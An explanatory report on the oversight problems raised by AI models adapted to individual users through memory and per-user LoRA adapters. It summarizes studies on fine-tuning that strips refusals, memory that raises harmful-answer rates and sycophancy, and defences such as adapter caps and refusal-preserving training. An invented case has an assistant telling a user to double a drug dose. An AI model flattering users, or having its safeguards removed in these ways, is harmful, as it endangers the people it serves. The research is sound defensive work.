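# Oversight and accountability for AI models adapted to individual users

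## How a model comes to differ from user to user

Per-user adaptation means changing an AI model's weights to suit one person, so that each user runs a slightly different model. Weights are the numbers inside a model, set by training, that determine how it responds; the language models behind chat assistants have billions of them. The companies that supply assistants have mostly given everybody the same weights, and the checks on AI developed on that assumption. A company tests a single model before release, outside evaluators test it again, and if somebody gets hurt, investigators and courts ask what that model did. If ten million users have ten million versions, it is much less obvious what a tester should test or whom a court should hold responsible.

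### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Both steps work in almost the same way. A program repeatedly gives the model some text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so each fine-tuned copy is as large as the original. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, takes up about 350 gigabytes, and *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that storing a hundred separately fine-tuned copies would take about 35 terabytes.

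Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Most weights sit in matrices, grids of numbers by which the model multiplies the signal passing through each layer. Take one such matrix, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and uses this in its place:

W + BA

The matrix B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks r, called the rank, in advance and keeps it small. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W entry by entry, but training changes only B and A. At the start, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and a new user's model behaves exactly like the shared model that all users start from.

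The full matrix W has d × k weights, while B and A together have r × (d + k). *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical values. With those values, W has 16,777,216 weights, and B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

Using two small matrices restricts the kind of change that training can make. A reduces any input to eight numbers and B expands those eight to the size of the layer's output, so the addition can change that output in at most eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task needs only a simple change of this sort, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. But the rank does not limit the size of the change, so a small adapter can still change behaviour a good deal. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training,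 even when the data look harmless.

### Many adapters on one server

A personal adapter is a LoRA or similar addition to the shared model, trained on one user's data. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) calls LoRA's small matrices "pluggable", and they can be added to the model in two ways.

An engineer can merge W and BA by computing their sum once and storing it, and the model then runs at its usual speed. Switching to another user means subtracting the old BA and adding a new one. But a busy server handles many people's requests together as one large multiplication, and a merged matrix is right for only one of those people. Hu and colleagues noted this limitation of their method.

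The other way is to keep the parts separate. The server multiplies everybody's input by the same W, looks up each user's A and B, runs that user's input through them, and adds the two results. In the example above, this adds only 65,536 multiplications per word-piece to the nearly 17 million that W requires. Finding and loading the right adapter also takes time, and Hu and colleagues suggested this arrangement for cases where delay is not critical. Either way, the adapted versions take little extra space. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 gigabytes in all, of which 350 are the shared model.

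Keeping the adapter in a separate file is better for anyone who may later have to investigate a reply, because an engineer can remove the adapter and see what the model does without it.

### Memory and instructions leave the weights alone

Two users can get different answers from identical weights, because a reply depends on the input as well as the model. Instructions are text that the provider (the company supplying the system) or the user writes to steer the model, such as "keep answers short" or "do not give legal advice". Memory is stored text about the user, often gathered from past conversations, which the system adds to the model's input alongside each new question. The model processes a stored line such as "lives in San Francisco" like any other text, and retains no trace of it once the line is deleted.

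An adapter contains no readable record of the user. It consists of a few million numbers, and no single number means that the user lives in San Francisco or dislikes doctors. Deleting an old conversation does not change the adapter until the provider retrains it without that conversation.

A product may well use all of these at once. It is then useful to treat everything that shapes one user's replies at one moment as a single unit, the personal variant. It consists of the shared model, the adapter, the memory, the instructions and any filters on inputs or outputs. The memory and the adapter may also draw on the same chats, so one remark by the user can affect a later reply through both.

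### One PEFT Per User

The early research form of this is One PEFT Per User, which Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, covers LoRA and other methods that train only a small number of weights. The shared model was Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with roughly 7 billion weights. Tan and colleagues first trained it on the general task with other people's data and froze it. They then trained a separate rank-8 adapter on each test user's own records, going through those records two or three times.

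They adapted two matrices in each layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and its matrices here are 4,096 square, so one user's adapter comes to 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 weights, about 0.06% of the model. (Tan and colleagues print 0.01% for LoRA and 0.06% for a rival method called (IA)³. The two figures look swapped, since they also write that the method with more trainable weights did better, and LoRA did best.)

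The tests came from LaMP, a public benchmark of personalization tasks such as guessing which tag a person would give a film or how many stars they would give a product. For each of seven tasks, Tan and colleagues used the 100 users with the longest histories. On film tags, the model without personalization was right 47.8% of the time. Putting one relevant past record into the input, which works much as memory does, raised that to 58.7%. The adapter alone reached 60.0%, and the two together reached 62.6%. This is a real gain, but four past records without the adapter did nearly as well, at 62.2%. On news headlines, the adapter made almost no difference.

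In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues cut each user's history down to the 100 records least like the question at hand. On a task of predicting which of two papers a researcher would cite, the version that looked up old records fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, below the model with no personalization. The adapter stayed at 68.3%, because it had learned something general about the person and applied it to different kinds of questions. This ability to generalize is the argument for adapters, but it also worries people who work on safety, since a leaning learned in one conversation could affect a very different one, with no stored sentence to trace it to. It is unclear how far this goes. Each user in the study did a single task, so the experiments could not show whether habits carry over from one subject to another, and none of the seven tasks measured safety.

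Later researchers have asked whether each user needs a separately trained adapter. Some methods assemble a user's adapter from pieces of other people's, or have a second network generate it from a description of the user. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, trained adapters separately for many users and found that they had a lot of structure in common. 32 directions learned from one group of users accounted for 54% to 68% of the size of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with under 1% for random directions. Their system, LINEUP, trains eight numbers per user instead of 4.19 million, and it beat One PEFT Per User and the other methods they tried on all six tasks.

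If that holds up outside the benchmark, overseers would have far less user-specific material to deal with. But the eight numbers alone don't determine a variant, because LINEUP also chooses which shared components to use based on the user's history and the question. Anyone reconstructing a reply would need those too.

### What companies had shipped by late 2026

The large assistants personalize mainly through memory. ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback, as Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. The startup, First Person Labs, was seven months old at the time and was founded on the premise that models can become more personal than this. It is unclear whether the company changes weights for each user or has released anything to users, so for now it is evidence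 only of where some people want the field to go.

River AI has far more money and a clearer record. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, incorporated it in April 2026, and in August it announced that it had raised $1.1 billion, according to The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own models*. River AI describes its purpose as creating "personal, continually improving AI", but its first product is a cloud service that developers use to customize open models of 35 billion to 1 trillion weights with LoRA, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. It markets the service to developers and companies that want a model fitted to their business. It plans to offer personal hardware and products built around personalization, and Verdict reported that giving individual users the same control is a "longer-term goal". A developer could presumably use such a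 service to train one adapter per person, but River AI would then be supplying the means rather than running a personal assistant for millions of people.

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2026) makes the most ambitious argument for going further. Gwern calls existing memory features "laughably simplistic" and proposes continuously updating each user's model weights so that the model comes to imitate that person's values and preferences. Gwern argues, partly on technical grounds, that no input is long enough to hold a lifetime of reading and email, that looking things up fails when the system cannot identify what to look for, and that an hour spent correcting a model with frozen weights leaves those weights unchanged. *Guardian Angels* is a proposal, though Gwern has founded a one-person startup on the idea.

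Gwern proposes that a model unsure of what counts as good should ask its user. This works well for matters of taste, but badly when the user is mistaken about a fact and the mistake could harm them. A model trained to share the mistake is less likely to ask, and if it did, the user would only repeat the mistake.

### What a single shared product made easier

When everyone has the same weights, a test on one copy is informative about every copy. Answers still vary with the input and with chance, but a tester can vary the input on purpose and ask the question many times. Recall is also simple, because the provider can replace one version with another for everyone. After an injury, an investigator can run the same model that the injured person used, and if it gives bad advice to anybody who asks, the fault is in the product. Memory already complicates this a little by adding text that differs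 between users, but an investigator can read that text and paste it into a fresh copy. Personal adapters change the model itself, so users no longer run the same one. A good test result for the shared model may not carry over to a particular user's variant, and withdrawing one bad adapter does nothing about others that went wrong in the same way.

How much of this a provider can repair depends on where the personal weights are stored. If they are on the provider's servers, its staff can copy them, test them and restore an earlier version, but if they are on the user's device, the provider sees only what the device sends back. Liquid AI is building in the direction of on-device storage. *Liquid AI builds personal AI around device-level context* (Anthony, 2026) describes efficient models that work within fixed hardware limits. Keeping context on a device doesn't prove that each user has different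 weights, but a device that can run the model has most of what a local adapter would need.

Users may instead own their adapters, as Tan and colleagues wanted, partly so that people would not have to hand their data to a company. Ownership here means control more than location, since an owner could keep the file anywhere and refuse to let anyone inspect it. The owner still depends on whoever provides the shared model, because an adapter works properly only with the model it was trained on.

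### The medicine case

In an invented case, an assistant has 10 million users, who share a model with 8 billion weights. The assistant keeps a memory for each user, and every night the provider retrains a rank-8 adapter for each user on its own servers. If the adapters have the same layout as those of Tan and colleagues, each holds about 4.2 million weights, roughly 0.05% of the shared model. In its standing instructions, the provider tells the model to refer questions about doses to a doctor or pharmacist.

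Nightly retraining on this scale would be expensive but plausible. Tan and colleagues took between 12 minutes and 12 hours to train 100 adapters one after another on a server with three graphics processors. At those speeds, training 10 million adapters a day would occupy between about 830 and 50,000 such servers around the clock. It would produce 3.65 billion successive adapters in a year.

One of the users distrusts doctors and often says so. Over six months, the provider retrains this person's adapter about 180 times on conversations full of that distrust, and the memory now includes a line saying the user prefers to avoid clinics. The user then mentions that a prescribed medicine does not seem to be working and asks what to do. The assistant tells them to double the dose. They do, and the overdose injures them.

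Nobody at the provider saw the exchange, and nobody knows whether a new user asking the same question would have gotten the same answer, or whether the line in memory would have produced it without the adapter. That night, the scheduled retraining job uses a history that now includes the bad advice. The new adapter overwrites the one that was running when the assistant gave the advice, and the old one is lost unless the provider kept a snapshot (a saved copy of the variant's changeable parts).

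## What tests of the shared model miss

Before release, providers mostly test a model by sending it questions one at a time with no user history. These stateless tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat. The provider in the medicine case could rely on a stateless test of its shared model only if the results also held for its 10 million variants.

People often conflate three claims about why test results for the shared model might not hold for personalized versions: that answers vary between users, that personalization makes a model less safe on average, and that it makes the model much less safe for a few people. The evidence for the first is strong. The evidence for the second is fairly good when personalization works through memory and mixed when it changes weights. There is very little evidence for or against the third. The memory results alone show that testing only the shared model is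 not enough.

### The same questions from 800 accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared the answers real people get with those from stateless tests, in which the model has no user history to draw on. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 questions, each in a new chat, and copy the answers into a survey. For the stateless tests, they put the same questions to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

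Nine of the questions asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants and credit cards. Asked for companies the user might like, the stateless model named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. For real users the figures were 35% and 37%. Real users got more varied answers on all nine questions, by all three measures of variety.

Recommendations should vary between users, so the four questions with a correct answer matter more for safety. Two came from the college medicine part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a benchmark of simple moral judgements. On one of the medical questions, real users between them received all four possible answers, including some that never appeared in the stateless test.

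The researchers also simulated users in three ways. They preceded the question with randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs, or with the WildChat conversations most similar to the question. They also used short invented profiles, such as a mayor working on public health or a retired person with eight grandchildren. Both kinds of WildChat history gave less variety than real users got, and the profiles tended to give more.

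The researchers then ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users, because using real accounts would have cost too much. Gemini's scores with a random history or a profile all fell below its lowest stateless score. The spread in scores was comparable to the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with a random history gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten stateless attempts. Some of that is chance, since two batches of ten stateless attempts would also differ on some questions.

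It is hard to know how much of the Tesla gap comes from personal history. ChatGPT and Gemini add instructions and settings that outsiders cannot see, and the study had no comparison group using empty accounts. The four benchmark questions are also unrepresentative, because the researchers picked ones on which stateless answers already varied. Half of the 1,606 people who began the survey dropped out, some because they did not want to log in. In a sample of shared chat links that the researchers checked, 27 of the 32 usable ones were in order, and four contained earlier conversation that should not have been there. Both models tested are now several generations old.

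Even so, the basic finding is hard to doubt. It is nearly true by definition for personal adapters, since an adapter that never changed an answer would be useless. But none of the 13 questions tested whether a model would refuse a dangerous request, so the study supports the first claim and leaves the other two open.

### Memory and harmful requests

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that personalised answers often lean towards the user, which should worry a safety tester more than if they scattered evenly around the tested answer. In their study, 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks, making 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without each student's history, and had another model judge whether each reply suggested that the person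 asking had done anything wrong.

Adding a summary of the student, much like a product's memory, raised excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after a synthetic conversation unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from any long conversation in the input.

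Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested harmful requests directly in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. Their benchmark, PS-Bench, has ten fictional people with long, innocent chat histories, and 750 harmful requests on subjects such as self-harm, financial crime and medical advice. The researchers ran five memory systems on five models, each time adding to the prompt the three stored memories that the system ranked most relevant. The version without memory used the same prompt without the personal details. This comparison is cleaner than the one with 800 accounts because only the memories differ.

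The table gives the attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests to which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Without memory | Memory system with the smallest rise | Memory system with the largest rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem) | 29.3% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) |
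| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LDAgent) |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations, by between 3.7 and 21.9 percentage points. Guo and colleagues report the increases in relative terms, as 15.8% to 243.7%. In the medical category, GPT-4o's rate rose from 8% to between 15% and 20%, depending on the memory system.

Their explanation is that true and harmless facts about a person make a harmful request look innocent. In one example, the model had retrieved memories of a user's hiking trips, mistook a dangerous request for a question about campfires, and gave instructions. They also found that adding memories moved Qwen3-8B's internal representation of harmful requests closer to that of harmless ones.

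The size of the rise depended on the type of memory store and the amount retrieved. Mem0, which stores condensed facts, had the smallest rise on four of the five models. A-Mem and MemOS, which store more detailed records of particular events, usually had larger rises. But A-Mem had the smallest rise on GPT-4o, so detail cannot be the whole explanation. With LDAgent on GPT-4o mini, the rate was 25.1% with one retrieved memory and 31.2% with ten. Adding a written profile of the user to three retrieved memories raised the rate by 5.6 points.

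The subject of the memories may matter most for test design. When the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, the success rate rose mainly for harmful requests on a related subject. A tester who gives the model an arbitrary set of memories could therefore miss most of the effect. In the medicine case, the tester would have to include the line about avoiding clinics when asking about a prescription.

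Some of the "harmful requests" in PS-Bench are odd, including one that merely offers the opinion that people should eat their dead pets. The histories are partly synthetic, and every request is a single message. The automatic judge did agree with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160 replies. The researchers connected the models to research and commercial memory systems, so the results do not cover the memory features and filters of a finished product such as ChatGPT.

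Still, two groups using quite different methods found that personal context made most of the models they tested behave worse. This is fairly good evidence that memory made models of that period less safe on average. The GPT 5.1 result suggests that newer models may resist this effect better, so a provider should measure it on its own model rather than assume a figure from either study.

### Changes to the weights

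The worry about changing a model's weights goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, though less than malicious data did. One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so a small change that makes the model start answering can undo much of that training.

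Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions and answers that Qi and colleagues had used. They trained each model on each set five times, changing only the random seed (a number that fixes chance details of training such as the order of the examples). Both models became substantially more harmful after training on either set. In the most extreme case, copies of the same model trained on the same data complied with 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. If that holds for personal adapters, two users with identical histories could have noticeably different levels of safety.

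Later and larger experiments have mostly found smaller effects. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) analysed 235 variants of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, all fine-tuned on harmless conversations. Safety fell by an average of 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant, and LoRA did better than the methods that train a kind of artificial prompt. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) trained LoRA adapters on medical, legal and financial data and found that the attack success rate of the safety-trained models rose by 3.3 points on average. *CSULoRA* (2026), which develops a protective method, found the loss of safety from harmless data so inconsistent that it added unsafe examples to get a dependable test.

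Part of the disagreement comes from poor measurement. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on multiple-choice questions and then gave them safety questions. Some models replied with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Paramkusham had counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", and the search missed refusals with curly apostrophes. This inflated one model's attack success rate several times over, which looked like a collapse in safety.

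Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Safety Offset Learning* that the results are also mixed because harmless data sets teach different things. They scored three models' responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). After training on ordinary harmless data, the models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, which is about the same as before training. After training on a different harmless set, they averaged between 2.08 and 2.82. The second set taught the models to answer innocent questions that they had tended to refuse, which also made them more likely to answer harmful ones.

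This is a problem for a provider that relies on screening users' data, because an automatic content filter flagged nothing in the damaging set. One of the damaged models also refused everyday requests about as often as before (3.5% against 3.0%), so ordinary use would have revealed little of the problem. However, Wang, Hu and colleagues built the set on purpose, and several sets built less carefully did much less damage. Personal histories might contain something similar by accident, since people do argue with refusals and sometimes get their way, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

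It is also unclear how well these data sets represent a person's chats. An adapter trained on chat transcripts learns partly from the model's own replies. When Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to everyday questions, it became far less harmful than when they trained it on people's answers to the same questions. That suggests personal adapters could be safer than the main results imply. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. Both of their 8-billion-weight models ended about where they began. Training for a personal adapter may end before safety recovers, since Tan and colleagues made only two or three passes through each user's records. None of these researchers retrained a model every night on a history that included its own recent mistakes, as the provider in the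 medicine case does.

The evidence is mixed on whether adapting a model's weights with harmless data makes it less safe on average. The loss of safety is often small with LoRA but sometimes large, and it is hard to predict from the content of the data. A provider therefore could not assume in advance that its own adaptation procedure is harmless. Methods for preventing the loss also need testing. One that mixed safety examples into the training data made Paramkusham's safety-trained models worse by 9.6 points on average.

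### A few users with much worse models

A small average loss could still hide a serious problem. Suppose the shared model complies with 10% of harmful requests, and the adapter raises this to 70% for one user in a thousand. The average across all users would rise to only 10.06%, a change too small for any of the benchmarks above to detect. But with 10 million users, 10,000 would have a badly unsafe assistant.

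PS-Bench offers some evidence that the risk differs between people. Guo and colleagues wrote a further 1,986 harmful requests to fit the lives of their ten characters. On Qwen3-235B, averaged over three memory systems, memory raised the success rate by 5.5 points for Audrey and by 21.3 points for Deborah, who has lost close relatives and friends and relies on the assistant for emotional support. On GPT-4o mini, memory made no difference on average for Evan, whose chats are mostly routine.

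The data cannot establish that the most dependent users had the least protection, though it would be worrying if they did. Each character had a separate set of requests, and some sets were harder to refuse than others even without memory. The gap between Audrey and Deborah could therefore reflect differences in their requests as well as between the characters. A test with ten invented characters also cannot reveal a failure that affects one user in a thousand.

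For weight changes, some individual results are much worse than the average. Paramkusham's models lost 9.6 points on average with one method, but up to 45 points in single configurations. In the study by Taraghi and colleagues, changes in safety had a standard deviation of 14.8 points across the Mistral variants, compared with 5.8 for Qwen. The study excluded another 29 trained variants because they crashed or could no longer hold a sensible conversation. That is reasonable in a study of safety, but a provider that trains millions of adapters automatically would have to find such failures before its users did.

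Most of this spread comes from differences in the model, the training method and the settings, which a provider would hold constant. The results would still vary with each user's data and with chance. To learn how much, someone would have to train adapters on many real people's histories with one fixed procedure and test the safety of each. No published study seems to have done this at any scale.

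The closest studies fall well short of testing the safety of models fine-tuned for individuals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested publicly released fine-tuned models, but its two main groups contained nine and five models, some of them deliberately unsafe, and developers had made them for tasks such as coding rather than for individual people. Jain and colleagues mention an earlier project that fine-tuned models on individuals' social media posts. Many participants called the results creepy or invasive, but those reactions are not a safety test. Sui and colleagues warn that personalization can reflect biases or manipulation in a user's history, but they do not measure how often it does. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) cautions that good average results can hide differences between demographic groups, based on experiments that adjusted a model's sensitivity to toxic language for real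 users without retraining it.

So the third claim is plausible and almost untested. Better data on refusals would not settle it for the medicine case. Nearly all of these tests measure whether a model refuses requests it should refuse, but the user in that case asked an innocent question about a medicine that did not seem to be working. A variant could pass every refusal test and still go along with someone who distrusts doctors. The advice study by Jain and colleagues is more relevant, but it covered personal conflicts and changed only the model's input. To find the dangerous answer before the user did, the provider would have had to ask ordinary medical questions of variants that already reflected such distrust.

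## Limiting what personal adaptation may change

A provider that cannot test ten million variants can still restrict what adaptation can change in any of them. It has to decide which behaviours a user may alter, then find a training method that keeps the adapter within those limits. Several organizations have published positions on which behaviours users may alter, and they mostly agree, but how to enforce such limits through training is much less settled.

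### Who may change what

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) has the fullest proposal. It sets limits at three levels, and a lower level can never override a higher one. The law sets the top level, so nobody may personalize a model to produce child abuse material or incite genocide. For some products, a regulator may add limits when it approves them. Each organization sets the second level, which covers behaviour that is legal but risky or disputed. For example, one developer might let users align a model with far-right or far-left values, while another allows only centrist positions. Users decide the rest, including reading level, style and what the model remembers.

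*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier version of the proposal, also separates restrictions (things a model must not do) from requirements (things it must do whatever the user prefers). Requirements could include presenting several viewpoints on whether to legalize cannabis and, in the medicine case, referring dose questions to a doctor or pharmacist. The law probably doesn't require that referral, but the provider does, and under this scheme the user may not train it away. The 2023 version doesn't say how a company should sort behaviours between the second level and the third, and most disputes will be about that sorting.

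OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly describes a small set of hard rules that bind everyone and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can override. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb because a hard rule forbids it, but it should generally agree to roast a user who asks, even though a default discourages abuse.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the rules around five values in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped most of its detailed style rules in favour of users' preferences and added a section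 on how models should use memories. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Anthropic similarly sets "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours of its model Claude and relies on judgment for the rest.

All of these rules describe behaviour that a company tries to train into a shared model, and OpenAI warns that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick). OpenAI's model has learned to put higher-ranked instructions above lower-ranked ones, but a personal adapter changes the weights that do this ranking rather than adding another instruction. Adapting to a user's habits could therefore weaken the model's adherence to a hard rule even if nobody asked the model to break it.

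### How much to leave to users

One argument for giving users wide control is that few people shape a shared model. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers have typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people to tune models for hundreds of millions. When asked what a wedding looks like, one early system favoured Western customs. People who write in dialect or have a disability may need more adaptation than others for an assistant to be as useful to them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also aimed to maximize users' autonomy as far as safety allowed. A patient who has managed a chronic illness for twenty years could reasonably resent an assistant that answers every question with "ask your pharmacist".

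Tight limits are meant to protect both other people and the users themselves. Someone could adapt a model to write misogynistic posts in bulk, and millions of models that each confirm their owner's opinions could leave a society more divided. Adaptation can also strengthen a user's mistaken belief or unhealthy dependence. Kirk and colleagues explicitly do not assume that people would, on reflection, endorse what personalization gives them.

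These arguments are often about different kinds of change, so they conflict less than they seem to. Autonomy is a good reason to honour a choice that someone made and can reverse, but a much weaker reason to honour a tendency that the model learned from their complaints through nightly training. The user in the medicine case never asked for an assistant that would agree with them about doses. A provider could therefore give people a lot of control through explicit settings while tightly limiting what the model learns through training alone.

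### Capping the size of the change

The simplest technical limit is a cap on how far an adapter may move the weights. For an adapter BA, the rule is

‖BA‖ ≤ c

where ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, and c is a number the provider picks. If training produces a larger adapter, the provider shrinks every entry in proportion until it fits. The cap guarantees that, for any input x to that matrix, the output moves by no more than c‖x‖. It guarantees nothing about what the model then writes.

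A cap on adapter size can miss adapters that remove most of a model's refusals. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a study of attacks on safety training, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful requests and answers. Ordinary training produced adapters with an average size of about 0.61 per matrix, and the model stopped refusing harmful requests altogether. Two modified training methods produced adapters averaging about 0.23, and the model refused at most 6% of requests. A cap of 0.3 would have shrunk the first kind of adapter and left the other two unchanged.

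Lee and colleagues were not testing caps, and a much lower one might work. But useful personalization requires some change to the model. It is unclear how much, and there seems to be no estimate of how much useful personalization a safe cap would prevent.

The cap needs to apply to the adapted model's distance from the shared model. If each night's training continues from the previous adapter and the cap applies only to the nightly change, a cap of 0.01 a night allows a total change of up to 1.8 after 180 nights.

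A small change in weights can have a large effect because a model chooses each word by scoring the candidates, and sometimes the top two scores are close. Suppose that, for some harmful request, the shared model scores "Sorry" at 2.0 and "Sure" at 1.6 as the first word, and always picks the higher. An adapter that lowers "Sorry" by 0.3 and raises "Sure" by 0.3 reverses the order, so the reply starts with "Sure" and continues from there. On most other questions the leading word is further ahead, so the same adapter doesn't change which word is chosen, and the model seems normal.

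Lee and colleagues found something similar inside the damaged models. They trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using an intact model's internal signals, then applied it unchanged after the attack. On all six models they studied, it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones well above chance. But with its original cut-off, it classified no more than 60% of requests correctly in 49 of 72 measurements. The two groups had stayed apart while both slid past the cut-off. (This may say little about safety training in particular, since models that had never had any separated the requests almost as well.)

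### Penalizing different answers

Since the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, a provider can measure the change in outputs instead and penalize it during training:

training loss = error on the user's data + β × KL(personal ‖ shared)

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the personal variant and the shared model give to the next word being w, and the sum runs over all possible words. The result is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Personalisation within bounds*, developers commonly use this kind of penalty when they train models on human feedback.

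The penalty does not guarantee that answers stay close, because training can always accept more divergence to fit the user's data better. It makes them likely to stay close on average, which can hide a serious exception. Suppose a model either advises a double dose or does not, and an adapter raises the chance that it does from 1% to 99% on one question in a thousand, changing nothing else. The divergence on that question is about 4.5, but the average over the thousand is only 0.0045, so the penalty barely affects training.

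A user's own chats might contain no questions about doses, so the provider could do considerably better by computing the penalty on a fixed set of medical questions, though it would have to think of the right ones. The penalty discourages wanted differences along with unwanted ones, so some loss of usefulness is hard to avoid. A large β on medical questions and a small one on matters of taste would reduce that loss.

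### Keeping changes away from refusal

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, try to protect one behaviour instead of all of them. Earlier research had found that a few directions in a model's internal signals largely determine whether it refuses a request. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri find those directions in the shared model before any adaptation and store them as the columns of a matrix R, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Multiplying any change by RRᵀ extracts the part of it that lies along the refusal directions. Training then minimizes

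training loss = error on the new data + λ × average of ‖RRᵀδ‖²

where δ is the change that adaptation makes to the signal at a given layer and word. A change at right angles to the refusal directions costs nothing. The method trains small edits to the signals rather than additions to the weight matrices, so a provider that uses LoRA could not adopt it unchanged.

As a stress test, they fine-tuned several models on ten harmful examples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with ranges over three sets of harmful requests. Circuit Breaker and REPBEND are earlier methods that reshape a model's internal signals.

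| Method | Attack success rate | Replies with a top harm rating | Accuracy on maths word problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | 69.0–75.0% | 65.5–69.0% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 21.5–27.0% | 32.5–36.0% | 73.0% |
| REPBEND | 10.5–14.5% | 26.5–29.0% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9–2.0% | 21.0–33.0% | 67.0% |

Measured by attack success rate, RefusalGuard almost eliminates the damage, but the harm ratings are hard to reconcile with that result. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that the model refused at least 98% of the requests, yet between 21% and 33% of its replies got a harm rating at or near the maximum. By harm rating, RefusalGuard is still far better than plain LoRA, but not consistently better than REPBEND. The near-zero attack success rates deserve some suspicion until someone explains the discrepancy.

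Accuracy was 9 points lower than with LoRA on maths, and 6 to 7 points lower on two other tests of general ability. The loss might be larger or smaller for a personal adapter, since none of these tests measured personalization.

The penalty is soft, so it makes the loss of refusal less likely but does not rule it out. It also covers only refusal, so it would not stop an adapter from learning to omit the referral in the medicine case.

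### Looking for safety in one place

Methods like this assume that an engineer can find and protect the part of a model responsible for safety. Lee and colleagues tested that assumption on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

They first damaged each model with harmful examples. Then they ran the damaged and intact copies on the same request and replaced the damaged copy's signal at one layer with the intact copy's for every word of the reply. The swap did little in the early layers but restored refusal from a certain depth onwards. They put that depth at about layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

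Freezing every layer up to that depth did not prevent the attack when Lee and colleagues repeated it with 100 harmful examples. Refusal still fell from at least 91% to 3% or less on all six models, because training damaged it in the later layers instead. On Llama, the depth at which a swap restored refusal moved up to layer 27 or 28.

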